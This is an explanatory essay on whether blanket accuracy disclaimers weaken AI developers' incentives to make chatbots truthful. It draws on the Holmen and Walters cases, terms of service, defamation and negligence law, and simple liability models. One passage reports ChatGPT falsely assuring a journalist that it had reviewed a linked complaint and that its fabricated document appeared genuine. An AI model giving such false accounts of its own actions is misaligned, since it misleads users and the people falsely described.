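# Do blanket accuracy disclaimers weaken incentives to make language models truthful?

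## What accuracy disclaimers say and how they could affect developers

An accuracy disclaimer is a notice in which a company warns users that its AI chatbot's answers may be wrong. OpenAI's ChatGPT, for example, carries the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." In August 2024 a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, the answer described a father serving 21 years in prison for murdering two of his young sons. No such crime had taken place. The answer did get his home town and the number and gender of his children right, according to *AI hallucinations* (2025) by noyb, the digital rights group that took up his case.

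noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. It argued that European data protection law obliges OpenAI to keep personal data accurate, and that a disclaimer does not lift the duty. OpenAI replied that the answer came from an older version of ChatGPT, to which it had since added web search. The example is a little less clean than it looks, because Holmen had run several searches that day, including one on his brother's name, and noyb conceded to the BBC that these could have influenced the answer.

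The argument over such notices is partly about fairness to people in Holmen's position and partly about incentives. Making a model more accurate takes money and time, and a developer (the company that builds and offers the model) may have less reason to spend either once it has warned everyone in advance. The question is whether the warning, and the weight that courts give it, reduces the pressure to improve factual reliability. Factual reliability means how often a model's factual statements are true, including how well it declines to answer or hedges when it lacks the relevant information.

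### The forms a disclaimer takes

The accuracy disclaimer most people have seen is the line under the chat box. Google's version, as quoted in BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini*, is "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it." Lines like this are blanket disclaimers because they are the same for every answer and don't show which answers are doubtful. Someone who asks for the capital of France sees the same words as someone who asks about an obscure neighbour.

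Users accept OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in effect since 1 January 2026, by using the service. They agree that "Output may not always be accurate", that they should not treat it as their sole source of truth, and that they are responsible for checking it before use. OpenAI provides the service "as is", meaning that it makes no promises about quality. It also caps its liability at $100 or the user's last twelve months of fees, whichever is greater.

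Other developers use similar terms. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) state that users of its chatbot Claude should not "rely on any Outputs or Actions without independently confirming their accuracy", and cap Anthropic's liability at $100 or six months of fees. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* for the chatbot Grok, dated 27 October 2026, are blunter, stating that users "should not rely on Output as the truth". Microsoft (2025) went furthest, stating in its assistant's terms that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only". Similar wording dates back to 2023, and after users circulated the line on social media, Microsoft said it would change it, according to ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms*.

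Google spreads its warnings over several documents. One of them, the help page *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps*, says that Gemini can "hallucinate and present inaccurate information as factual" and advises users to double-check what it produces about people. The advice about people is closer to a specific warning, which is tied to a single answer or kind of question and says what is doubtful there. But a user who has just asked Gemini about a person is unlikely to see advice on a help page.

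These clauses are nearly universal. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, examined the terms of six services (ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat) as they stood on 6 November 2025. Two annotators answered 59 questions about each service, and a colleague with experience of legal terms settled their disagreements. None of the six companies gave any assurance of accuracy, and all six disclaimed warranties, for both paying and non-paying users. A customer therefore cannot get a promise of accuracy by buying a subscription or switching to another of the six services.

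The same companies promote their products for uses that their terms warn against. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* that OpenAI's service terms rule out diagnosis and treatment as intended uses. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and said in its announcement that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness.

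Some disclaimers appear only after an extra click. The Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reported that Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, showed no health disclaimer when an answer first appeared. Readers had to press "Show more" and go to the end of the longer text, where the disclaimer was in smaller, lighter type.

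The remaining form is a hedge inside the answer, such as a remark that the model has no access to a document or could find no source for a date. Such a hedge can be a specific warning. A lawyer can write a blanket disclaimer once, but a useful hedge, unlike the other forms, requires a model that can tell its weak answers from its strong ones, which is part of factual reliability.

### Why models fabricate

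A chatbot's answers come from a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which word is likely to come next. The model writes an answer by making that prediction repeatedly, adding one word (or piece of a word) at a time. The basic procedure doesn't check whether the answer is true. When the training text repeats a fact thousands of times, the likely word is usually the true one. The text may contain almost nothing about a private citizen, but the model still produces a likely-sounding continuation. The answer about Holmen opened by describing him as someone who "gained attention due to a tragic event", and a plausible next sentence after that opening describes a tragedy. The result is a fabrication, often called a hallucination, which is a false statement that a model produces without support in its sources.

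Developers can reduce fabrication through measures such as connecting the model to web search or training it to answer "I don't know", though common training and testing methods still reward guesses over such answers. However, Simone Stumpf, a professor of responsible AI at the University of Glasgow, told the BBC that even people who work on these systems often do not know why a model produced a particular output. That matters in court, where an injured person may have to show what a careful developer would have done differently.

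### The law in outline

Defamation is the branch of law that deals with false statements that damage a reputation. In the United States a claimant generally has to establish four things:

- the defendant made a false statement of fact about the claimant, with a defamatory meaning;
- the defendant published it, which in this context means communicating it to at least one other person;
- the defendant was at fault;
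- the claimant suffered harm, which courts presume in some cases.

A disclaimer can affect the first three. If a reasonable reader who has seen the warning would not take the answer as fact, the claim fails on meaning. OpenAI has also used its terms to contest publication. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* (2024), the company argued that users own their outputs and are responsible for them, so ChatGPT is merely a private drafting tool. A developer can also contest fault by offering its warnings as evidence that it was careful, or at least not reckless. The law firm Haynes Boone reports that the Georgia trial court in the same lawsuit gave weight to OpenAI's warnings when considering both meaning and fault.

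How much fault a claimant must prove depends on who the claimant is. A private person usually has to show negligence, a failure to take the care that a reasonable actor in the same position would take. A public figure has to show actual malice, which doesn't require ill will but does require that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Actual malice is hard to prove against a company whose model composes each sentence on demand, because normally nobody at the company has seen the sentence before the user does. It is easier to prove if the victim has reported the falsehood and the model keeps repeating it. The negligence standard gives developers a much stronger incentive to improve accuracy, because a court can examine what they did about it, whereas a developer that is only careless has little to fear under actual malice.

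Product liability is a separate body of law, in which US courts distinguish three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design, such as one cracked bottle in a sound batch. A design defect makes the whole product line more dangerous than it needed to be, which claimants commonly try to prove by pointing to a feasible safer alternative. A warning defect is a failure to warn adequately of a risk that users would not recognise themselves. Makers are strictly liable for manufacturing defects, meaning they are liable for harm however careful they were. Many states apply a test closer to negligence for design and warning defects.

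False answers fit the manufacturing category badly, because the model that fabricated is usually working as built. A disclaimer is a direct reply to a claim about missing warnings. It is a much weaker reply to a claim about design, where the complaint is that the developer could have built a model that fabricates less. (Whether a chatbot's words count as a product in the first place is a matter of dispute.)

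Under contract law, terms bind only the people who agreed to them. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their terms as an agreement between the company and "you", the user. A third party, meaning someone harmed by an answer shown to another person, never saw or accepted the disclaimer. Holmen was a user when he typed in his own name. If a neighbour had typed it, Holmen would have been a third party, and a liability cap in the neighbour's contract could not have limited Holmen's claim. The customers of a deployer, a business that uses another company's model to serve them, may also have no contract with the developer.

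Indemnity terms and defamation law both blur this line. Anthropic, SpaceXSI and Microsoft require users to indemnify them, that is, to cover the company's costs from certain claims connected with their use of the service. OpenAI requires this only of businesses and organisations. These terms cannot stop a third party from suing, but they may let the developer recover its costs from the user, at least in theory, since few individuals could pay a large sum. Under defamation law, a third party's claim depends on how the reader would have understood the statement, and the reader did see the warning. A notice that Holmen never accepted could therefore still count against him, as evidence that his neighbour had no good reason to believe the story.

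### Two routes from the disclaimer to the developer

A disclaimer could change a developer's incentives by lowering the amount the developer expects to pay in legal claims over false answers. If its models give F potentially harmful false answers in a year, each with a probability p of leading to a successful claim, and such claims cost D on average, the developer's expected liability is F × p × D. Preventing one more false answer reduces that liability by p × D.

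In a hypothetical case, a developer's model gives a million false answers, each with a one in 100,000 chance of leading to a successful $50,000 claim. The developer would expect ten claims costing $500,000 in total, so halving the false answers would save $250,000. If a disclaimer defeated four out of five claims, the same improvement would save only $50,000. If instead all ten claimants were users and a court held each of them to a $100 cap, it would save $500.

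The calculations assume that the disclaimer protects careful and careless developers equally. If courts instead gave it weight only when the developer had also worked seriously on accuracy, a developer that neglected accuracy would lose the disclaimer's protection. In that case p would rise, and the disclaimer could even strengthen the incentive to improve accuracy. The disclaimer's effect therefore depends largely on why courts honour a warning, as well as how often they do.

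Disclaimers could also affect developers through users, though the direction of this effect is harder to predict. A warning may make users trust the model less and check more of its answers. Checking reduces overreliance (accepting a model's answer when it is wrong) and prevents some of the harm that people could sue over, which by itself makes accuracy less urgent for the developer. But checking takes time and shows users how often the model is wrong. Some will switch to a service that needs less checking, and the risk of losing them gives the developer a reason to improve accuracy. A blanket disclaimer does little to help users choose a service, because competing products carry nearly identical ones.

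Users may also ignore disclaimers. Davidson and colleagues take it as well established that people tend not to read terms of use, so any effect on behaviour probably has to come from the short line on the screen or from hedges in the answers. If users ignore those too, the developer would still have its protection in court, but users would be no more careful than before. That combination is the worst for accuracy, and judging how common it is requires evidence about both courts and users.

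People who have considered the problem take one of three positions. The first is that blanket disclaimers remove the pressure on developers to make models accurate, because users and the people described in false answers bear the consequences of errors instead. The second is that the pressure remains, because a warning does not bind third parties, defeat every legal claim or stop dissatisfied customers from leaving. The third is that a warning is harmless only under certain conditions, for example when it is specific to the doubtful answer or when the developer must also show that it took reasonable care to prevent the error.

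## The case that disclaimers remove the pressure to be accurate

The view that disclaimers remove the pressure to be accurate is based on the economics of accidents, in which a company spends money to prevent harm as long as doing so saves more than it costs.

### The developer's calculation

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) gives the standard version. Someone who might injure others spends x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. If an accident does harm h, the total cost to society is x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. An injurer who always has to pay for the harm faces the same total, so the level of care that minimizes the injurer's costs is also the best one for society.

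With millions of users, it is easier to count a developer's accidents than to speak of the probability of one. Let N(x) be the number of damaging falsehoods a year when the developer spends x on accuracy, s the share of the resulting harm that it has to pay for, and R(x) the revenue it loses because errors drive customers away. The developer then tries to minimise

x + s × N(x) × h + R(x)

and keeps spending until the next dollar saves less than a dollar of liability and lost revenue combined. A disclaimer that courts honour lowers s. The harm itself, N(x) × h, stays where it was unless readers become more careful.

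Suppose a developer's model produces 1,000 damaging falsehoods a year, each doing $50,000 of harm, and a $10 million fix would halve them. The fix would prevent $25 million of harm, so a developer that had to pay for all of it would buy the fix. If only 10% of its liability survived the disclaimer, the fix would save the developer just $2.5 million, and the developer would leave the errors in place even though fixing them would prevent more harm than it cost. On liability alone, the fix is worth buying only if more than 40% of the liability survives.

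Customers also give a company a reason to reduce errors. If halving the errors brings in $6 million of business, liability has to supply only the remaining $4 million of the incentive, which is 16% of $25 million.

| Share of liability that survives | Liability saved by the fix | Liability saved plus $6 million of custom | Does the $10 million fix pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $25 million | $31 million | Yes, on liability alone |
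| 40% | $10 million | $16 million | Yes, but only with the custom |
| 16% | $4 million | $10 million | Breaks even |
| 10% | $2.5 million | $8.5 million | No |

The share of liability that must remain for a developer to invest in accuracy is likely to rise as the model improves. Suppose another $10 million would halve the 500 remaining falsehoods and bring in another $3 million of business. This second fix prevents $12.5 million of harm, so it still benefits society more than it costs, but the developer will pay for it only if the disclaimer leaves more than 56% of its liability in place. A disclaimer can therefore leave the cheaper improvements profitable while making others unprofitable that would still be worth their cost to society.

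### People who never agreed to the warning

In Shavell's basic theory, the injurer and the victim are strangers with no contract between them, which fits third parties well. A person whom ChatGPT describes falsely to somebody else may have no subscription to cancel, so the $6 million of customers' business in the example has little bearing on such falsehoods. Some readers will leave a service that misinforms them about other people, but only if they find out. For third parties, the relevant threshold may be closer to 40% than to 16%.

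Polinsky and Shavell, who are sceptical about liability, make the same distinction in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010). They doubt that customers' lawsuits do much to make widely sold products safer, because customers can punish a dangerous product by not buying it. They think the case for liability is stronger when a company injures strangers, such as fishermen whose waters an oil spill has polluted, because the market does not penalise the company for that harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's reasoning to the chain of companies behind an AI product. Where several parties could each reduce a risk, a party that faces no liability has less incentive to invest enough in reducing it.

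Customers at least accept the terms, and a developer could in principle compete by offering better ones. Choi and Spier (2014), in *Should Consumers be Permitted to Waive Products Liability?*, give a reason to doubt that one would. In their model of a competitive market, a promise to pay damages could give manufacturers a reason to take care, but each firm gains by cutting the promise and lowering its price. This is because generous damages appeal most to the customers who are most likely to claim them, a problem called adverse selection. A developer that guaranteed its model's answers would presumably attract the people with the riskiest questions. Adverse selection could explain the near-identical terms that Pandit and colleagues found at six services, though the similarity doesn't prove that it does.

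### Gossip, rumour and libel law

Mark Walters, an American radio host and gun-rights advocate, was a third party of this kind. In May 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation, had brought against the attorney general of Washington State. ChatGPT instead described a nonexistent lawsuit in which the foundation's founder accused Walters of embezzling its money, and it fabricated the full text of the complaint. It also falsely stated that Walters had been the foundation's treasurer.

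When Walters sued OpenAI, the company relied on its warnings as a defense. In *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), Walters's lawyer, John Monroe, replied that OpenAI was running "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who admits that a story may be untrue and then tells it anyway. Monroe argued that libel law would be very different if a few disclaimers were enough to avoid liability.

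Under the Georgia case law that Monroe cited, the test is whether a reader could reasonably take the words as describing actual facts, and even labeling a story "fiction" does not settle the matter. OpenAI offered ChatGPT as a research tool, and people expect facts from such a tool. OpenAI had cited cases in which a disclaimer or a cautious phrase defeated a claim, but Monroe answered that the statements in those cases were opinions, predictions or advice. ChatGPT's sentences about Walters were flat assertions, and the only caution was generic. Riehl testified that he found them "very convincing", but the court, which ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, concluded that he had not believed them.

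Monroe also argued that the warnings showed OpenAI was at fault. A company that constantly tells users its product makes things up, he said, knows it is circulating falsehoods, and that knowledge amounts to actual malice. This argument is weaker, because knowing that a system sometimes errs is different from knowing that a particular sentence is false or probably false. Accepting it would also have the perverse effect of making a developer that kept quiet about its model's errors safer in court than one that admitted them.

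Monroe had a stronger reply to OpenAI's argument that Walters had to identify a person at the company who had acted with malice. OpenAI conceded that human review of every answer was not feasible. Monroe pointed out that a company could then escape liability because it had built a machine that publishes without people. If courts accepted both of OpenAI's points, a developer could defeat negligence claims by citing its warning and actual malice claims by showing that no person reviewed the answer, and s would be close to zero for much of defamation law.

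The law professor Eugene Volokh argued in *Large Libel Models?* (2023) that disclaimers should not defeat libel claims over AI output. He restated the argument in *Defamation, Responsibility, and Third Parties*, a post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy. His argument there starts from the familiar point that users cannot waive a third party's rights.

Under libel law, a newspaper that falsely calls a named man a child molester cannot avoid a lawsuit by adding that the report might be inaccurate. A front-page notice that some of its stories contain errors would help it even less, and the disclaimer under a chat box is closer to that notice. Someone who repeats a slander is liable for it even if they call it a rumour. According to the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US case law, someone who repeats a libel is liable even if they say they don't believe it.

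Some courts allow the press to report accurately that a responsible organisation has made serious charges against a public figure, and people may pass on certain rumours to protect a friend or relative. Volokh also argues that courts would not have needed these privileges if admitting doubt were already a defence.

A label can work if it makes clear that the text contains no factual claims, as with parody or fiction. Volokh observes that AI companies do not describe their chatbots as writers of fiction, since that would be bad for business. Instead, the companies "tout their general reliability" and acknowledge a risk of error.

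Volokh's argument complicates the view that disclaimers remove the pressure to be accurate. If courts follow the doctrine as he describes it, a blanket disclaimer hardly lowers s in defamation cases, and there is less to worry about. The worry is that courts will depart from the doctrine for AI and give developers a protection that newspapers never had. Volokh concedes that liability would have drawbacks too, because lay judges and juries would have to evaluate complicated technical claims about which designs are feasible.

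### A warning in place of accuracy

A disclaimer can also lower liability by changing what counts as careful. Shavell explains that under the negligence rule, an injurer that has met the court's standard of care pays nothing for the harm that remains. If the court sets the standard at the right level, this rule works as well as making the injurer pay for all the harm. The developer in the example would buy the $10 million fix, because otherwise it would have to pay for all the harm.

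A warning costs almost nothing, and a court might count it as part of reasonable care. Suppose a court would accept either a $10 million fix for some of a model's falsehoods or a warning plus $1 million of accuracy work. A profit-seeking developer would choose the second and would then owe nothing for the falsehoods the fix would have prevented. A third party harmed by one of them could still sue, but the claim would fail because the court would find that the developer had taken reasonable care.

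Courts may give warnings too much credit because warnings are easier to observe than most other precautions. Shavell notes that a court cannot include a precaution it cannot observe in the standard of care, so injurers will neglect such precautions under a negligence rule. A screenshot can prove that a developer displayed a disclaimer, but an outsider would find it much harder to establish whether the developer's training rewarded guessing or how much it spent on checking answers about private people.

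The negligence rule also tends to leave out how often the injurer engages in the risky activity. A careful driver is not liable for driving too much. For a developer, the comparable choice might be how often its model answers questions about obscure people instead of declining. A developer that already met the standard would have no legal reason to train its model to decline more often.

It is unclear how far courts accept warnings as a substitute for efforts to reduce errors. The Walters court relied on both OpenAI's warnings and its efforts to reduce errors, according to law professor Eric Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, so the case does not establish that warnings alone would have been enough. Goldman adds that if disclaimers alone can defeat defamation liability, "this litigation genre is moot". He also notes that a company of OpenAI's size in effect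 sets the industry standard by which courts will judge it. All the large services already use blanket disclaimers, so a court that looks to industry custom will find that developers customarily warn users.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes a similar substitution in cyber insurance, where companies and their insurers sometimes find lawyers more attractive than safety engineers when they want to limit liability. Companies may then bury the findings of their own investigations, because a document that explains what went wrong could become evidence of negligence. This evidence shows that the pattern can occur, but not how common it is among AI developers.

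### Advertising reliability and disclaiming it

Volokh's remark about touting reliability also suggests how advertising could weaken the pressure to be accurate. When liability is weak, some of that pressure is supposed to come from the risk of losing revenue. That risk depends on which errors customers notice or expect, and advertising shapes what they expect.

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) compare companies' descriptions of their chatbots with their disclaimers. Microsoft likened using its new Bing to having a research assistant at your side and invited users to "Get an actual answer," but warned in its disclaimer that responses could sound convincing and still be incomplete or inaccurate. Google described Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, as a "creative and helpful collaborator" and elsewhere as an experiment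 that might give inaccurate information.

The advertisement protects the company's income by keeping customers from leaving, which holds down R(x), and the disclaimer protects it by holding down s. A developer that can both promise accuracy and disclaim it has less to gain from being accurate than one that has to choose. Users can learn from experience, but only slowly when they can't easily tell that an answer was wrong.

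### Falsehoods that nobody can sue over

Wachter and colleagues are less concerned with spectacular fabrications such as the Walters lawsuit than with what they call careless speech. They define it as text that answers a factual question, presents itself as authoritative and has at least one of several defects. The text may:

- contain invented or incorrect facts;
- draw on a single viewpoint where there are several;
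- leave out vital context;
- give no sign of uncertainty;
- lack references, cite sources that it does not rest on, or summarise them wrongly.

Inaccurate answers misinform people a little at a time, and the errors spread into teaching, research and the text used to train later models. Usually no single person loses enough to sue. Wachter and colleagues reviewed EU law as it stood in 2024 and found only scattered duties to tell the truth, mostly limited to particular professions, sectors or public bodies. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell users that they are dealing with a chatbot, but this requirement does not cover the accuracy of its answers.

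They see a possible opening in a German case about Google's autocomplete, which suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" beside a businessman's name. The Federal Court of Justice found that this infringed his rights, even though the suggestions came largely from other people's searches, because users expect suggestions to have some connection with the person. But the court required Google to act only once it knew of the problem, and the case concerned harm to one man's reputation, whereas careless speech usually doesn't damage a particular person's reputation.

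Wachter and colleagues therefore propose a new legal duty for developers to minimise careless speech. Developers would have to align their models with reliable and varied sources, publicly report how they do so, and involve the public in decisions on contested subjects. The University of Oxford's *Large Language Models pose a risk to society and need tighter regulation* (2024) adds that developers would put truthfulness ahead of persuasiveness, helpfulness and profit, and build fact-checking and confidence scores into their products.

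The paper calls the problem "largely a problem of incentives", because truthfulness is one goal among many and present incentives favour reducing liability over telling the truth. Its proposal supports the wider claim that developers have too little reason to be accurate, but it is weaker evidence against disclaimers. If nobody can sue over careless speech, developers face no liability for it with or without a warning, and striking down every disclaimer would not change that. Disclaimers would start to matter if legislators created a duty to take care and then let developers satisfy it by warning users.

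### Whether liability is large enough to matter

The worked example compares a disclaimer with full liability, but a developer may not face full liability even without a disclaimer. A person whom a chatbot describes falsely in a private conversation may never find out, and others will decide that the sums are too small or the case too hard to pursue. Suppose that without a disclaimer the developer would pay for only 5% of the harm. The fix would then save $1.25 million in liability and bring in $6 million of new business, which is less than its $10 million cost, so the developer would reject it with or without the disclaimer. If the fix brought in more than $10 million of new business, the developer would pay for it in both cases. With $6 million of new business, the disclaimer changes the decision only if it lowers the share of the harm the developer pays for from above 16% to below it.

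Research on other products suggests that liability often matters less than the theory implies. Polinsky and Shavell reviewed studies of three industries during a period when lawsuits became much more common:

- **Small aircraft.** Manufacturers' liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. The fatal accident rate had been falling for years, and it did not fall any faster.
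- **Cars.** A statistical analysis of deaths from 1950 to 1988 found essentially no effect. In five case studies, manufacturers fixed safety problems mainly because of their reputations and pressure from regulators.
- **Childhood vaccines.** Lawsuits over the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from an average of two a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987. The vaccine's safety did not change.

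Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that the literature is small and open to criticism. The industries also differ from chatbots in ways that weaken the comparison. Aircraft buyers have good reason to study safety records, a regulator supervises the manufacturers, and most of the people at risk use the product. None of this is true for someone in Walters's position. The car studies also found that lawsuits could speed up improvements by attracting bad publicity. A disclaimer would prevent that publicity if it ended cases early.

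Some recent theoretical work also suggests that modest liability may do little for accuracy. In *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026), rising liability at first makes doctors use an AI tool less for disadvantaged patients, and the developer shifts its investment towards accuracy for those patients only once liability passes a threshold. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that sells to several competing businesses, which bear the cost of accidents. The developer may underinvest in safety because its fees do not capture the full benefit of a safer model. Making the developer liable gives similar results because the parties can shift the cost through the fee. But Tsoy's model assumes that someone in the supply chain always pays for accidents, and no one in the chain pays when a disclaimer defeats a third party's claim.

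The effect of a disclaimer also depends on the size of the company. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) points out that many AI legal services come from young companies with limited funds, and that a company will disregard any liability beyond its assets. A disclaimer may therefore weaken such a company's incentives less, because the threat of damages was already limited. The largest developers can pay large damages, so the argument about incentives applies more strongly to them.

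Hylton (2013) observes that, for product liability generally, economic theory can only predict incentives, and judging the overall effect takes empirical work. For disclaimers, developers' records of complaints and settlements would show how large s was to begin with. Budgets and internal messages, which sometimes become public in lawsuits, would show whether anyone cut accuracy work because the legal risk seemed low. Researchers could also compare error rates before and after a court changed the weight it gave to warnings, although models have been improving anyway, and they would face the same difficulty as with the aircraft.

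Comparing a single model's answers about living and dead people may be more informative. In the United States, families generally cannot sue for defamation over false statements about dead relatives. If fear of liability drives accuracy work, developers should have reduced fabrications about living people faster than those about equally obscure dead people. Bad publicity could produce the same gap, since falsehoods about the living make better news stories. But if there were no gap, it would be hard to argue that defamation law puts much pressure on developers that a disclaimer could remove.

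## The case that disclaimers leave the pressure intact

Developers say they work on accuracy as well as issuing disclaimers. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* quotes a Google spokesperson who called hallucinations a well-known issue "which we disclose and work hard to minimize." On this view, courts should give a true warning some weight, but the developer still has to answer for carelessness and still loses customers when its model is wrong.

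### The warning as a form of honesty

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), its main brief in the Walters lawsuit, lists the warnings that the journalist Fred Riehl had received. The public announcement of ChatGPT described its limitations, as did the sign-up screen. Riehl accepted the terms of use twice, and the version in force when he used ChatGPT warned that output might not "accurately reflect real people, places, or facts." A similar warning appeared under the text box throughout the conversation.

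These statements were all true, and Riehl knew it because he had already seen answers he called "flat-out fictional." A company that knows its product makes mistakes should tell people, whatever the law requires. If courts gave warnings no weight, a developer would get no legal credit for being candid.

ChatGPT also gave Riehl warnings specific to his task, which were far more useful than the line under the text box. It told him that it could not open the link he had pasted, and later that its knowledge ended in September 2021, long before the lawsuit he was asking about. An expert for OpenAI testified, according to ABA Journal, that the output "contained clear warnings, contradictions and other red flags."

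ChatGPT's contradictory replies to Riehl are a problem for the honesty argument. When he pasted the same link again, ChatGPT apologised and claimed to have reviewed the document. He asked whether it could read the link, and it answered yes. When he objected that the reply had nothing to do with the real complaint, it told him the document appeared to be genuine. The general warning accurately described the tool, but ChatGPT's assurances about this particular answer were false. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Fortune that companies can't get around defamation law "just by slapping a disclaimer on."

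Google's position has a similar tension. In January 2026, it told a federal judge in Illinois that ordinary users would not believe its AI Overviews conveyed facts, because disclaimers accompany them, according to *Google* (2026) by Mealey's, a legal news service. A few months later, after losing a case in Munich, the company said that "the overwhelming majority of responses provide accurate information," according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026). If that is right, an ordinary user has good reason to believe any given answer, even with a disclaimer.

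### What negligence law still asks of a developer that warns

OpenAI's expert witness, Jules White, wrote that all the major models available to the public could make up information, and that predicting and preventing every such error was "nearly impossible." White also thought that any attempt to correct answers in real time would undercut the tool's main benefit, which is writing new text in seconds.

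Judge Tracie Cason rejected Walters's argument that OpenAI was negligent simply because it released a model that it knew would fabricate. In the passages of the ruling quoted on Eric Goldman's blog, Cason reasoned that such a rule would amount to strict liability, because a developer could not operate a model like ChatGPT without facing liability for every mistaken output, however much care it had taken.

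White's evidence helps developers less today than it did in 2024, because it concerned a version of ChatGPT that had no internet connection. OpenAI has since added web search, which makes it more practical to check answers against outside sources. The evidence is also only about eliminating errors. A developer that cannot eliminate them may still be able to halve them at a reasonable cost, and OpenAI's brief does not estimate that cost.

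In negligence cases, courts ask what a reasonable publisher in the developer's position would have done, and a notice under the text box is only part of the answer. In *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), Clay Calvert, who writes on media law for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concludes that the ruling gives companies an incentive both to reduce fabrication and to warn users, because Cason credited OpenAI for doing both. A developer that had only posted a notice would indeed have had a weaker defence. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* similarly advises businesses, "Disclaimers alone are insufficient."

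Calvert (2025) had been more worried before the ruling. In *Suing OpenAI for ChatGPT-Produced Defamation*, he warned that if judges accepted OpenAI's "we-warned-you argument", claimants could never win as long as the company gave enough warnings. He wrote that letting a business escape liability gives it no incentive to improve its product.

The ruling does not entirely resolve that worry. OpenAI had asked for judgment on several independent grounds, including that no reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact. A court that accepts this ground can dismiss the claim without asking whether the developer was careful. But Cason reached that conclusion about a reader in Riehl's position, who had been using ChatGPT for months and had the real complaint in front of him. A developer cannot count on the next reader having those advantages. If that reader knows nothing about the subject,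 the outcome may well depend on whether the developer was careful. Much of the remaining legal pressure probably comes from that uncertainty.

Google has met the same uncertainty in Delaware, where the activist Robby Starbuck is suing over false accusations by its AI tools. Google argued that its disclaimers meant no reasonable person would rely on the answers, and that they also ruled out actual malice. In July, the judge refused to dismiss the claim, partly because no evidence yet showed which disclaimers the readers had seen (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). A developer may therefore have to pay for months of evidence-gathering even if its disclaimer eventually defeats the claim. That cost gives developers a reason to improve their models, because models that produce fewer damaging falsehoods attract fewer such lawsuits.

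Those costs fall unevenly. Eric Goldman notes on his blog that a negligence standard raises expensive factual questions, such as which companies make up the industry and whether the defendant should have adopted a newer technique that works better than the usual ones. Smaller developers may struggle to meet a standard based on OpenAI's resources.

### Precaution by both sides

Users can also prevent harm from false answers, by checking an answer before they act on it or pass it on. The economic argument against disclaimers left this out by considering only the developer's precautions. Economists call a situation where both sides can prevent harm bilateral precaution, and their general advice is to assign each precaution to whoever can take it most easily. If a user can check a claim in a minute and the developer would need months of work to prevent the error, the user should check, and a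 warning is an easy way to prompt that. Compensating users for every false answer would discourage checking, because people who expect compensation have less reason to be careful.

Suppose users check a share f of n answers, at a cost of k per check, and that every check catches the error before it does harm. As before, the developer spends x on accuracy, and its model produces N(x) damaging falsehoods that each do harm h. The total cost to society is

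x + f × n × k + (1 − f) × N(x) × h

or the developer's spending, plus the cost of the checks, plus the harm that gets through.

Now suppose ten million answers about named people contain 1,000 damaging falsehoods, each causing $50,000 in harm. The expected harm is $50 million, or $5 per answer, while checking an answer costs $1. If users check everything, they spend $10 million and prevent all of the harm. The $10 million fix from the earlier example, which halves the number of falsehoods, would prevent only $25 million in harm for the same money.

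If users check only 5% of answers, they spend $0.5 million and prevent $2.5 million of harm, and $47.5 million remains.

| Share of answers checked | Cost of checking | Harm prevented by checking | Harm remaining | Further harm the $10 million fix would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10 million | $50 million | $0 | $0 |
| 60% | $6 million | $30 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| 5% | $0.5 million | $2.5 million | $47.5 million | $23.75 million |
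| 0% | $0 | $0 | $50 million | $25 million |

Each check costs $1 and prevents $5 of expected harm, so it is worth making however few people check. The more users check, the less harm the developer's fix can prevent, but the fix is worth its cost to society as long as users check fewer than 60% of answers. If a court excused the developer because users ought to check, and only 5% did, the developer would avoid spending $10 million that would have prevented $23.75 million of harm.

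The argument from competition also depends on users checking what models tell them. Users can choose among rival models, and a developer whose model fabricates more than the others should lose business. According to White's report, OpenAI's models continually top various benchmarks, which suggests that the company cares how it compares. But users can punish only the errors they find, and if they checked 5% of a model's claims, they would find about 50 of the 1,000 falsehoods.

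The $1 price is also open to question. OpenAI argued that Riehl could "easily verify" the answer because he already had the complaint. Riehl suspected almost at once that the story was false, but he took up to an hour and a half to be certain. At $30 an hour, that is as much as $45, nine times the expected harm per answer in the example. Checking is much faster when the user supplies the text. Earlier that day, Riehl had pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and received an accurate summary, which he could compare with the original on his screen.

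### Who checks, and against what

In the simplest version of the theory, the person who can take the second precaution is also the one who would suffer the accident. For example, a pedestrian who looks before crossing avoids being hit. But when a language model gives a false answer about someone, the user is the one who can check it, while the person it describes suffers the harm.

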